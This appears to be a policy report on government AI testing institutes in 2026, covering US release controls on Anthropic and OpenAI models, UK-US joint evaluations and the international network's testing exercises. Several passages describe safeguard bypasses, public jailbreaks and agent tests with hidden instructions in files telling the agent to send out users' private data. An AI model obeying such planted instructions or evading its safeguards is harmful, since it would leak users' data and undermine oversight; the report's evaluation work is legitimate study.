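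The president signed a different plan on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) asks developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. NIST, the US institute's parent agency, is only consulted on the design. The order also bars the use of these provisions to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

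Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, traces that disclaimer to a fight within the administration's coalition. An earlier draft had given the government 90 days. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, after calls from technology leaders, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks. The president signed the shorter version 12 days later.

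The order moved the most important decision away from the institute that had been doing the testing. A week later, officials told the institute to stop publishing reports on models while they implemented the order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Testing continued, but developers no longer had to worry that the institute would publish a critical finding, and outsiders lost a way to check whether later government decisions followed the evidence.

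### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone.

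The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and that in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. It concluded that the method had not given access to any of the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusually dangerous.

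Government testers had examined Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but their work does not appear to have led to the directive. *Check Before Launch*, in which the think tank Third Way argues for compulsory testing, stresses that the government had made no systematic finding that Fable 5 was riskier than other models. The institute became more involved after the directive. It joined talks with the company the following Monday, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, and tested the safeguards again.

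Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company wrote that the institute had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the institute's own department had restricted a model whose original safeguards the institute's testers rated highly. The institute has not published a report that could be used to check Anthropic's account.

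On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, set conditions. Anthropic had to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick wrote that the department could bring the restrictions back if the company did not comply.

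Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, staff to work beside its evaluators, and computing power for its research. A testing institute would otherwise have to negotiate for these, and the US institute is likely to benefit from them. But Anthropic made the promises under pressure from the department's export powers, which officials had used because of another company's discovery.

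The episode is also unusually good evidence of what legal force adds to a request. The Deep Dive reports that officials first tried to get Anthropic to hold back the release. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company's chief executive resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic withdrew both models the day the directive arrived, even though it thought the directive was wrong.

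The legal basis was doubtful. American export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. But an essay in the Harvard Law Review found that the rules were hard to apply to access to a model's future answers, which do not exist until someone asks for them. The government could in principle have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

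### GPT-5.6 and the choice of partners

Two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science and technology policy, wanted OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners first, and asked the company to do so. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American developer before a launch. A source told Axios that the government had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

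OpenAI agreed and on 26 June opened a preview to around 20 companies, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. The US institute then tested the model further, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The company released the model widely on 9 July, after the administration gave what Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) called a "green light".

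The release of GPT-5.6 is the clearest case in 2026 of the institute's tests affecting an American release decision. The White House delayed the release because of general concern about the model's abilities, and the institute's tests helped persuade the government to end the delay less than two weeks later. The public cannot know whether a bad result would have prolonged the delay.

OpenAI complied with the process but objected to it. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) quotes the company's view that this kind of government access should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them.

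In July the White House also took a larger part in deciding who could use new models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had been choosing which partners received their strongest cyber models. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) relayed a CNBC report that these choices would need government approval through a programme called Gold Eagle. A White House official told CNBC that the companies still decided the timing and scope of their releases. The report mentioned no role for the US institute in choosing partners.

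The government finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it a month later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced a lawsuit by the campaign group Protect Democracy to obtain information about the framework.

### The demand for incident reports

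Anthropic then disclosed incidents involving its AI and government systems. On 9 October a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report security incidents with their models. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) presents the demand as a response to those disclosures, so it did not depend on a finding by the US institute. The task force adopted its charter the following week (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

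Reports of this kind could help an institute decide what to test, because a company may know of many more cases in which its agents exceeded their instructions than an outside tester has seen. But Anthropic disclosed its incidents and then faced a new demand from the White House, which might make other companies slower to report theirs voluntarily. LawAI, a research organisation that studies law and AI, argues that voluntary reports have proved insufficient and that the government needs mandatory reporting and the power to investigate.

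| Date in 2026 | American measure | Who decided | Part played by the US institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | President; the NSA's director decides which models are covered | Its parent agency is consulted |
| 12–30 June | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Joined the talks and tested the old and new safeguards |
| 26 June–9 July | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | Tested the model before its wide release |
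| July | Government approval of early partners | White House, according to CNBC's sources | None reported |
| 9 October | Demand for incident reports | White House task force | None reported |

### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in Lawfare in October that the administration had created a licensing system in practice. Conner made the case more fully in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the think tank. Conner argued that no single measure amounts to a licence, but that together they let the president decide which standards a model must meet, who receives it early and when the public can use it. Conner also argued that developers would treat later requests as orders because they had seen the government shut off Anthropic's models.

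The administration says no developer needs its permission. Shortly before the wide release of GPT-5.6, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointed to the disclaimer in the June order. Just Security, a legal website, argued that the order could not lawfully have created a mandatory permit system anyway, because it cited no statute that would allow one.

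Both the administration's account of the order and Conner's account of how developers behaved are correct. OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but it would have risked the same treatment Anthropic had received two weeks earlier. Critics of regulation reached a similar conclusion. Dean Ball, who had proposed the voluntary testing period in May, called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

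Under an ordinary licensing law, companies would at least know what they had to prove and could challenge a refusal in court. The NSA's threshold is secret, and the June order gives developers no enforceable rights. That makes it easier for a government to favour a friendly company or punish a critic. Conner considers this a serious danger because the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's refusal to allow some military uses of its models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that officials could use control over releases to restrict speech.

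Government purchasing could make the system harder for developers to avoid. Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, expects agencies to start by preferring suppliers whose models have been through the government's process, and later to make the process a requirement. Federal security checks for cloud services similarly began as guidance, became in practice a condition of selling to the government, and eventually entered statute. Companies that build a developer's model into their own products would pass the requirement on to the developer.

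This route could increase the US institute's influence if agencies relied on its tests. In March 2026, the institute agreed to support evaluations for a platform through which federal agencies try out and adopt AI. Tillipman wants the institute to publish the common method for testing frontier models, accredited outside assessors to share the work, and the NSA to contribute secret information about threats. For now, the NSA makes the designation, and the institute supplies evidence that officials can disregard.

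### State laws that require disclosure

American states have written public duties for AI developers into law, while the federal government has mostly negotiated with developers in private. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and state how much outside evaluators were involved. An institute can compare these statements with its own test results.

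Developers must also tell California's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must regularly send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, which institutes have had trouble seeing. These reports are confidential, but the state may pass incident reports to the federal government, which could share them with the US institute. The UK institute would have to ask the developer or the US institute for them.

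SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as its own. Guidance from the US institute could therefore gain legal force without an act of Congress.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, which requires incident reports within 72 hours, gives the state the power to approve models. These laws help an institute mainly by making it illegal for a company to make false statements to the public, whereas a company that misleads an institute during voluntary testing may lose only goodwill.

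Congress could replace these laws. The law firm Pillsbury noted a bipartisan draft in June that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law before overriding the states, and to make the US institute the government's main evaluator of frontier models. The proposal would give the institute the legal footing it lacks and leave developers with a single set of rules to lobby over.

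### Britain's missing law

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said more cautiously that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

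No such Act has followed. British regulators can apply existing law to particular uses of AI, and the Online Safety Act covers some chatbots, but neither gives the UK institute a right to test a frontier model. If the institute finds a serious danger, it can tell the developer, warn the public or brief ministers, but ministers have no specific power to stop the release either. The parliamentary committee's proposal would create one.

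A British law could turn the institute's current access into a right, but it would work less well against an American company than against a British one. The company could delay releasing its model in Britain. The American government could also forbid it to share the model, as the White House request of September 2026 showed on a small scale. British ministers would then have to choose between enforcing the law and keeping the institute's existing access.

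### Would powers make the institutes better or worse?

Supporters of compulsory testing argue that a voluntary body cannot make a developer follow a costly decision. Third Way objects that developers can stop working with the US institute at any time, and says no government would tolerate this in other industries that could threaten public safety. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argued that the Anthropic episode proved the voluntary approach was failing, and called for the kind of permanent body that the June order had avoided.

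The record so far supports them on the central point. Developers have fixed flaws that institutes reported, but no developer is known to have held back a release because of an institute's finding. Anthropic resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 but obeyed an order to do so. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, but by then it could see what had happened to a rival.

Opponents answer that an institute with legal powers would learn less. Under voluntary arrangements, developers have given testers models without safeguards, unreleased prototypes and their monitors' private reasoning. A company that expected those materials to be used against it would involve its lawyers and might hand over only what the law required. Engineers who now speak freely about a model's weaknesses would have reason to say less. Testing could also slow down if each request had to follow a procedure that would hold up in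 court.

A hypothetical example illustrates this disagreement. Suppose a new model has ten serious faults, of which eight are easy to fix and two would require a long delay. An institute that relies on voluntary cooperation finds 90% of each kind, but the developer fixes only the easy ones, or 7.2 faults on average. A regulator meets more resistance and finds only 60% of each kind, but it can compel the developer to fix everything it finds, which averages 4.8 easy faults and 1.2 that require a long delay.

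The voluntary institute gets more faults fixed, 7.2 against 6. If each costly fault would do *h* times as much harm as a cheap one, though, the regulator prevents more harm when

4.8 + 1.2*h* > 7.2, or *h* > 2.

On these numbers, the case for legal powers depends on whether the faults that developers refuse to fix are more than twice as harmful as the ones they fix willingly. For frontier risks, the refused faults could easily be far worse, since developers are most reluctant to act when the dangerous ability is also what makes the model valuable. If legal powers made developers less candid than assumed here, the threshold would rise. For example, if the regulator found only 30% of the faults, *h* would have to exceed 8.

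The American events give some idea of how large that loss might be. After the June controls, Anthropic promised the government more access than before, and OpenAI sent experts to help the institute test GPT-5.6, so background pressure did not stop either company from cooperating. But both wanted to get a valuable product back on sale or into wide release, and a company under pressure can provide plenty of access while keeping its doubts to itself. The US institute also did not have to threaten them, because other officials already had.

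The objection that legal force is too slow is weaker than it first appears. The American government resolved the GPT-5.6 case in less than two weeks and the Anthropic case in 18 days, but without clear rules or a public explanation. The AI Act's procedure would probably take longer if a company contested it. A law could let testing start at once and reserve the slower procedure for orders to delay or withdraw a model.

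Such a law could also keep the testers separate from the officials who issue orders. The institute would have a right to a minimum period of access and would send its findings to a separate authority. That authority could restrict a release for a limited time, giving reasons that a court could review. Developers would still know that a bad result could hurt them, so they would be somewhat less candid. But the institute could promise not to pass on minor flaws that developers fixed promptly, which would give engineers a reason to keep reporting them.

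Some developers say they would accept a government power to block deployments. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner also accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, if the government must disclose the restriction and the courts can review it. Under either proposal, officials would need test results that could withstand a challenge, and an institute would have more influence over a release than the American institute had in June.

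## Testing jointly: the British and American institutes

Institutes can get expertise, a second opinion on a result, or a model to test from one another. The British and American institutes have worked together in this way more than any other pair. They have published three joint evaluations of named models, and their partnership outlasted a change of government in Washington. But the partnership did not protect the British institute in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold their new models.

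### What two institutes have to settle

Two teams that test the same model have to choose between repeating each other's tests and running different ones. Repeating a test with the same settings checks the first result. Running different tests covers more ground, but when the scores disagree, the teams cannot easily tell whether the cause is the model or the test.

The two institutes also need access to the same model at the same time. Each has its own agreements with developers, so a company's agreement with one does not commit it to giving the other access. Even when a company gives both access, one team may receive a version with a newer safeguard, and the two would then be testing different products.

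Involving a second government in testing makes secrets harder to keep. The developer wants as few people as possible to see an unreleased model. Each institute also has private test questions, which its partner could leak if it had copies. Results from classified work can be shared only with people who have the right clearance.

The partners then have to divide the work. Giving each topic to the team that knows it best saves time, but leaves nobody to check that team's results. They also have to agree on who publishes and when. A joint report has the authority of two governments, but either government can delay it.

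In April 2024 the two institutes signed an agreement, which AISI summarised as a plan to test models jointly and to share research, access to models and expert staff. The governments said they intended to hold at least one joint test of a model that was already public. By the end of the year the institutes had gone further and tested two models before release.

### Two pre-release tests in 2024

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, and the institutes published their joint evaluation of it on 19 November. They had tested the model's abilities in biology, cybersecurity, and software and AI development, and attacked its safeguards. They compared it with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

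The evaluation of OpenAI's o1 followed on 18 December, about two weeks after the model's release. It covered the same three kinds of ability but not safeguards, and it added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models.

The institutes mostly ran different tests side by side. In cybersecurity, the US institute used a set of 40 public challenges. The UK institute combined public challenges with others it had developed privately, and reported results by skill level.

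| Model | Cyber test | Model's success rate | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US institute, public challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK institute, apprentice level | 36% | 29% |
| OpenAI's o1 | US institute, public challenges | 45% | 35% |
| OpenAI's o1 | UK institute, apprentice level | 36% | 46% |

Both times, the two teams disagreed about whether the new model was better than its best competitor. The American testers put Sonnet slightly behind and o1 ahead, and the British testers found the reverse. The small number of challenges explains part of the disagreement. In the American test, Sonnet solved 13 of 40 challenges (32.5%) and its competitor solved 14 (35%). The choice of tasks probably explains much of the rest, since a model can be good at cryptography puzzles and poor at breaking into websites.

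The two institutes' tests ranked the models differently, which nobody would have known if only one institute had tested them. The joint reports thus showed that a single cyber score was a poor basis for deciding which of these models was more dangerous. This was useful to developers who were then writing safety frameworks with capability thresholds.

The teams agreed more closely on other subjects, which makes those findings harder for a developer to dismiss. Both found the upgraded Sonnet ahead in software work. It scored 57% against 48% in an American test of improving machine-learning models, and 66% against 64% on British software engineering tasks. Both teams also got past its built-in safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks.

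The reports came out after both models were on sale, and neither mentioned a change the developer had made because of the tests. They show that the institutes got access to the models, which is some evidence of influence on developers, but they are better evidence that two governments could run sustained technical work together.

### What survived the change of government

The partnership continued after President Trump took office in January 2025. That year, both institutes tested Anthropic's safeguards by attacking them and reported weaknesses to OpenAI. But AISI's list of posts includes no joint pre-release evaluation of an American model after o1, though the institutes may have run some without publishing them.

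In September 2025 the two governments signed a memorandum called the Technology Prosperity Deal, which also covers nuclear energy and quantum computing. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) announced that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between the institutes. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* gives them a "shared mission to promote secure AI innovation", partly through work on standards and metrology, the science of measurement. The new wording suited the American institute, which had recently dropped the word "safety" from its name.

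The memorandum also provided for a working group of ministers within six months and formal meetings every year, according to techUK's *UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025). That is more than a declaration usually contains, but the schedule is for ministers, not for the staff who test models. The joint evaluation that the institutes published ten months after the signing is better evidence that their staff were still working together.

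### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The US institute had been testing Chinese models on its own. In late 2025 it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI. NIST reported that the model was the most capable Chinese one at the time of its release but still behind the leading American models. The British and American institutes tested its successor, Kimi K3, together.

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, so the institutes had little time. They published a preliminary assessment of its cyber abilities on 23 July. They did not need the early access they depend on with American companies, because K3 was already on the market.

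One test in the joint assessment was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University (CAISI, 2026). It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks in June, scored 24%.

The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. K3 never achieved it, while the strongest models achieved it on average on 20 of the 41 flaws.

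The institutes also ran K3 on The Last Ones, the UK institute's simulated company network. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven of ten for the two best closed models.

The institutes concluded that K3 performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models, and these numbers support that. But in the UK institute's April tests, three months earlier, the second-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had averaged 16 steps. If the conditions were similar, K3, which anyone would soon be able to download, was about as good at this attack as Opus 4.6.

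K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks during the tests. The institutes had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public uses those models with the safeguards on. An attacker who cannot get past those safeguards might therefore find K3 more useful than a stronger American model.

Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so they estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than for other models. The Last Ones is undefended, so K3's one success in ten attempts shows a threat to small, weak networks more than to well-protected ones.

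Moonshot later released the weights as planned, under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes had not asked it to wait, and nothing in the public record suggests that the assessment changed what the company did.

The institutes had more visible effects on each other. An American government report relied partly on an attack simulation that British staff had developed. The UK institute also helped the American institute publish at a time when officials had told the American institute to stop releasing reports on models. Officials may have allowed this report because it showed a Chinese model trailing American ones. British participation makes the result more credible to readers who suspect that motive, since the UK institute had its own reputation to protect.

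The UK's AI Security Institute wanted to go further and had said it would run the same tests on K3 as on other open-weight models once the weights were public. By late November, its list of posts included no such evaluation.

### How Britain lost early access and regained it

In the summer of 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the UK institute could test almost every frontier model before release, as Sandle reported for Reuters. Weeks later, an important model came out that the institute had not tested.

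Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. The Financial Times reported that the company had not given the UK institute the model before the launch, although comparable American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time Anthropic had launched a model without the institute testing it first. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

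According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, like Britain, did not have Mythos 5.1, though it began testing the older Mythos 5 in the same month after months of talks.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Trump and Prime Minister Andy Burnham met at the United Nations the same day.

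Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the UK institute until the American government had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before developers shared the models with partners. The official said that the American review came first "because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

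Politico's report relied on that official and one other person, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. Henry de Zoete, who runs the UK institute, acknowledged that it did not have access to Anthropic's model.

Anthropic appeared to have complied. When it launched Mythos 5.1, it had written that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the US government to include international partners. The government's wishes therefore probably also explain what happened on 1 September, although Anthropic has not said so.

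The US institute does not appear in these accounts as a source of the request. It was under pressure from the same office. Gizmodo noted that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials behind the June order to stop publishing the institute's reports. That pressure left the British testers' closest partner in a poor position to argue for them.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Reuters wrote in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) that American developers could again give the UK institute early access. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions.

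The only reported cause is private lobbying by Narayan. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, cites the Telegraph for this and adds that the restored access covered models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Narayan may well have made the difference, but British officials would also want to credit a British minister. American reviewers may instead have finished with the September models. The White House has not given an explanation.

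The UK institute has since tested at least one important model early, running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in the week before its launch. By late November it had published no evaluation of a new Anthropic or Google model made after the reversal, though it may have tested some privately.

TNW had suggested distinguishing an exception from a policy by checking whether Anthropic's next frontier model reached the UK institute before release. OpenAI's next frontier model has since reached the institute before release, but the public record does not settle whether Anthropic's has.

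### How much Britain depends on Washington

The American government needed only a request, not a law or an order, to interrupt British testing, and at least one company seems to have complied. The companies had good reason to listen after June's export controls. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, had treated those controls as a sign that access to AI was becoming a matter of national security.

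Neither the UK institute's greater size nor a signed agreement that mentioned shared access to models protected it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned in July that it was unclear "whether and on what terms" Britain would have access to the most advanced AI.

Seventeen days passed between Politico's report and the reversal, but that understates the interruption, because Mythos 5.1 had been out for 40 days by then. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the White House request also applied to the models the two companies launched on 22 September.

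A rule that puts American review first could also shorten British testing without banning it. The presidential order of June 2026 asks for up to 30 days for such a review. Suppose a developer has a model ready 30 days before launch. If both institutes start then, each has 30 days. If the American review comes first and takes 20 days, the UK institute has 10, which is enough for its automated tests but probably not for the manual work that follows a worrying result. If the review takes all 30 days, the UK institute can't start until launch day.

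A strict version of that rule would make joint testing like the institutes did in 2024 impossible, because both teams need the model before release. The British testers could still check American results afterwards, but they could not discuss findings with the Americans while there was time to run another test.

Observers disagreed about how significant the episode was. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "just the start of what is to come", and thought that no serious British strategy could rely on the UK institute for more than another two years. McBride argued that Washington increasingly sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and could come to view a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

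Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more worried about safety than about Britain's position. He pointed out that the UK institute has more overall capacity than the American one. If the better-equipped team sees fewer models, testers are likely to miss more dangers, including dangers to Americans.

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that testing should be compulsory, although a British law would do little when the American government had told a developer not to share.

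McBride's forecast looks too pessimistic so far. The American government changed its position within weeks, and OpenAI soon gave the UK institute another model before launch. There is also no sign that the companies had wanted to end British testing. The September dispute is evidence that the American government can interrupt access whenever it chooses. It is much weaker evidence of how often the government will do so, and one successful round of lobbying gives little assurance that access would survive a future dispute that also involved trade or defence.

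The UK institute could make itself less vulnerable to losing early access by doing more work that does not require it. It can test open-weight models once they are public, as it has with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and develop tests that American evaluators want to use. Neither would replace access to the strongest American models before launch, but developing such tests would give the US institute a practical reason to want the UK institute included.

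### Agreements with Australia, Germany and others

Britain has also made agreements with several other countries, and most of them promise less specific work than the American one did.

| British partner | Date | Subjects | Joint model tests on AISI's list by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, through the research institute Inria | February 2024 | AI safety research | None |
| United States | April 2024 | Joint tests, shared research and model access, staff transfers | Three |
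| Singapore | November 2024 | Research, global norms, frameworks for safety testing | None |
| Australia | May 2026 | Good practice in evaluation, shared research findings | None |
| Germany | June 2026 | Safe development of advanced AI, understanding and managing its risks | None |

The table counts only tests by two countries, not exercises by the whole Network. The UK institute also announced a partnership with Canada's institute in May 2024. Canada later helped pay for the Alignment Project, a British-led research fund that had raised £27 million by February 2026. This is sustained cooperation through funding rather than testing, and research money can be useful to a partner with few testers of its own.

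The Singapore agreement was the broadest of the later ones. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* describes it as covering safety tests throughout an AI product's life, from development to use.

The Australian agreement is between two institutes, so particular staff can be made responsible for carrying it out. Its two tasks are realistic for a body that the Australian government had announced only six months earlier. A new institute can learn a great deal from seeing how an experienced one runs its tests, even without access to an unreleased model. The clearest sign of success would be an Australian evaluation that used British methods or corrected a British result.

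Germany's arrangement is a joint statement by two governments, and Germany does not have its own seat in the Network, where the EU's AI Office represents the Union. The aims in AISI's summary are so broad that almost any future project could count as fulfilling them. Germany could still be a valuable partner, because it is the EU's largest economy and has influence over how the Union treats developers, but no one can judge the statement until it leads to a named project.

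The first joint report came nearly eight months after the American agreement was signed in April 2024. By late November 2026 the Australian agreement was six months old and the German statement almost five months old, so neither was late by that standard.

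## Coordinating ten institutes in one network

Each of those agreements links Britain to a single partner. The ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to work as a group. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: advancing research on the risks of advanced AI, developing common practices for testing it, looking for shared ways to interpret test results, and helping countries at every level of development take part.

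### What outside analysts asked for

Analysts wanted more definite projects than these. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, published shortly before the San Francisco launch, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) advised the members to choose urgent topics that suited their technical skills and on which ten institutes could achieve more together than separately. Their best example was safety frameworks, which developers had promised to write although few people agreed on what one should contain. They also advised the Network not to decide how much risk is acceptable, because that depends more on values than on evidence.

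They also wanted members to share test results, which would let an institute that cannot test a new model learn what others had found. But a developer might refuse to hand over a model if the results would go to ten governments, and governments often keep findings about cyberattacks or weapons to themselves. The analysts therefore proposed sharing some information through secure channels and the rest openly, such as testing software and definitions of an AI incident.

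*Safer together*, a commentary from the think tank The Future Society on the OECD's AI policy website, recommended that institutes specialise. One might concentrate on responding to incidents and another on technical tests, so that they would compete less for scarce experts. The commentary warned that members could come to depend on a partner that later stopped cooperating for political reasons. It also proposed mutual recognition, in which institutes would accept one another's tests of a model, so that developers would not face similar tests in several countries.

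Mutual recognition only works if institutes get similar results from the same model. The Network's first joint exercise found that they often did not.

### Why one model got three different scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They deliberately used easy public tests, because they wanted to learn about the process of joint testing and not about the model. Their experts met every week and wrote down each choice they made. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores:

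| Institute | School maths problems | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5% |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7% |

On the maths problems, Singapore initially counted almost three times as many wrong answers as the United States. The teams shared their code and reviewed the model's answers together. They found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and that they had set different limits on how much the model could write. After they corrected for these differences, the gap almost disappeared.

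The reading scores, by contrast, differed because the American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The British and American margins of error were less than half a percentage point, so chance cannot explain a gap of more than nine points. All three scores were legitimate, but the American one came closer to the best the model could do.

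Institutes can find programming differences by sharing code, but they have to agree on what a test is for before they can compare scores like these.

### Testing in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. The members wanted to know whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. They translated questions about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks to produce about 6,000 new prompts, and tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), another AI model graded the answers and speakers of each language then checked the grades.

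Human reviewers disagreed with the automated grader more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, although its grades had looked fairly consistent before the review. The rate reached 15.0% for Telugu, spoken mainly in southern India, and 18.9% for Japanese, so the problem was not confined to languages with little training data. An institute that relied on the automated grades could have reported a difference between languages that was caused by the grader.

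The UK also ran Mistral Large on hacking tests. These included the 40 tasks of a public benchmark called Cybench, in English and Korean, and 13,000 prompts from a private French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. This time the members agreed on their prompts in advance and all used Inspect, the UK institute's testing software, so they spent much less time reconciling results than in the first exercise.

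### Testing agents

The largest exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the tests of hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both sets of tests.

The tests for fraud and leaks gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools for jobs such as sending email or moving money. Some tasks were openly harmful requests. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's private data to a stranger. The rest were vague enough that a careless agent could cause harm, such as a request to email someone when the address book listed two people with that name.

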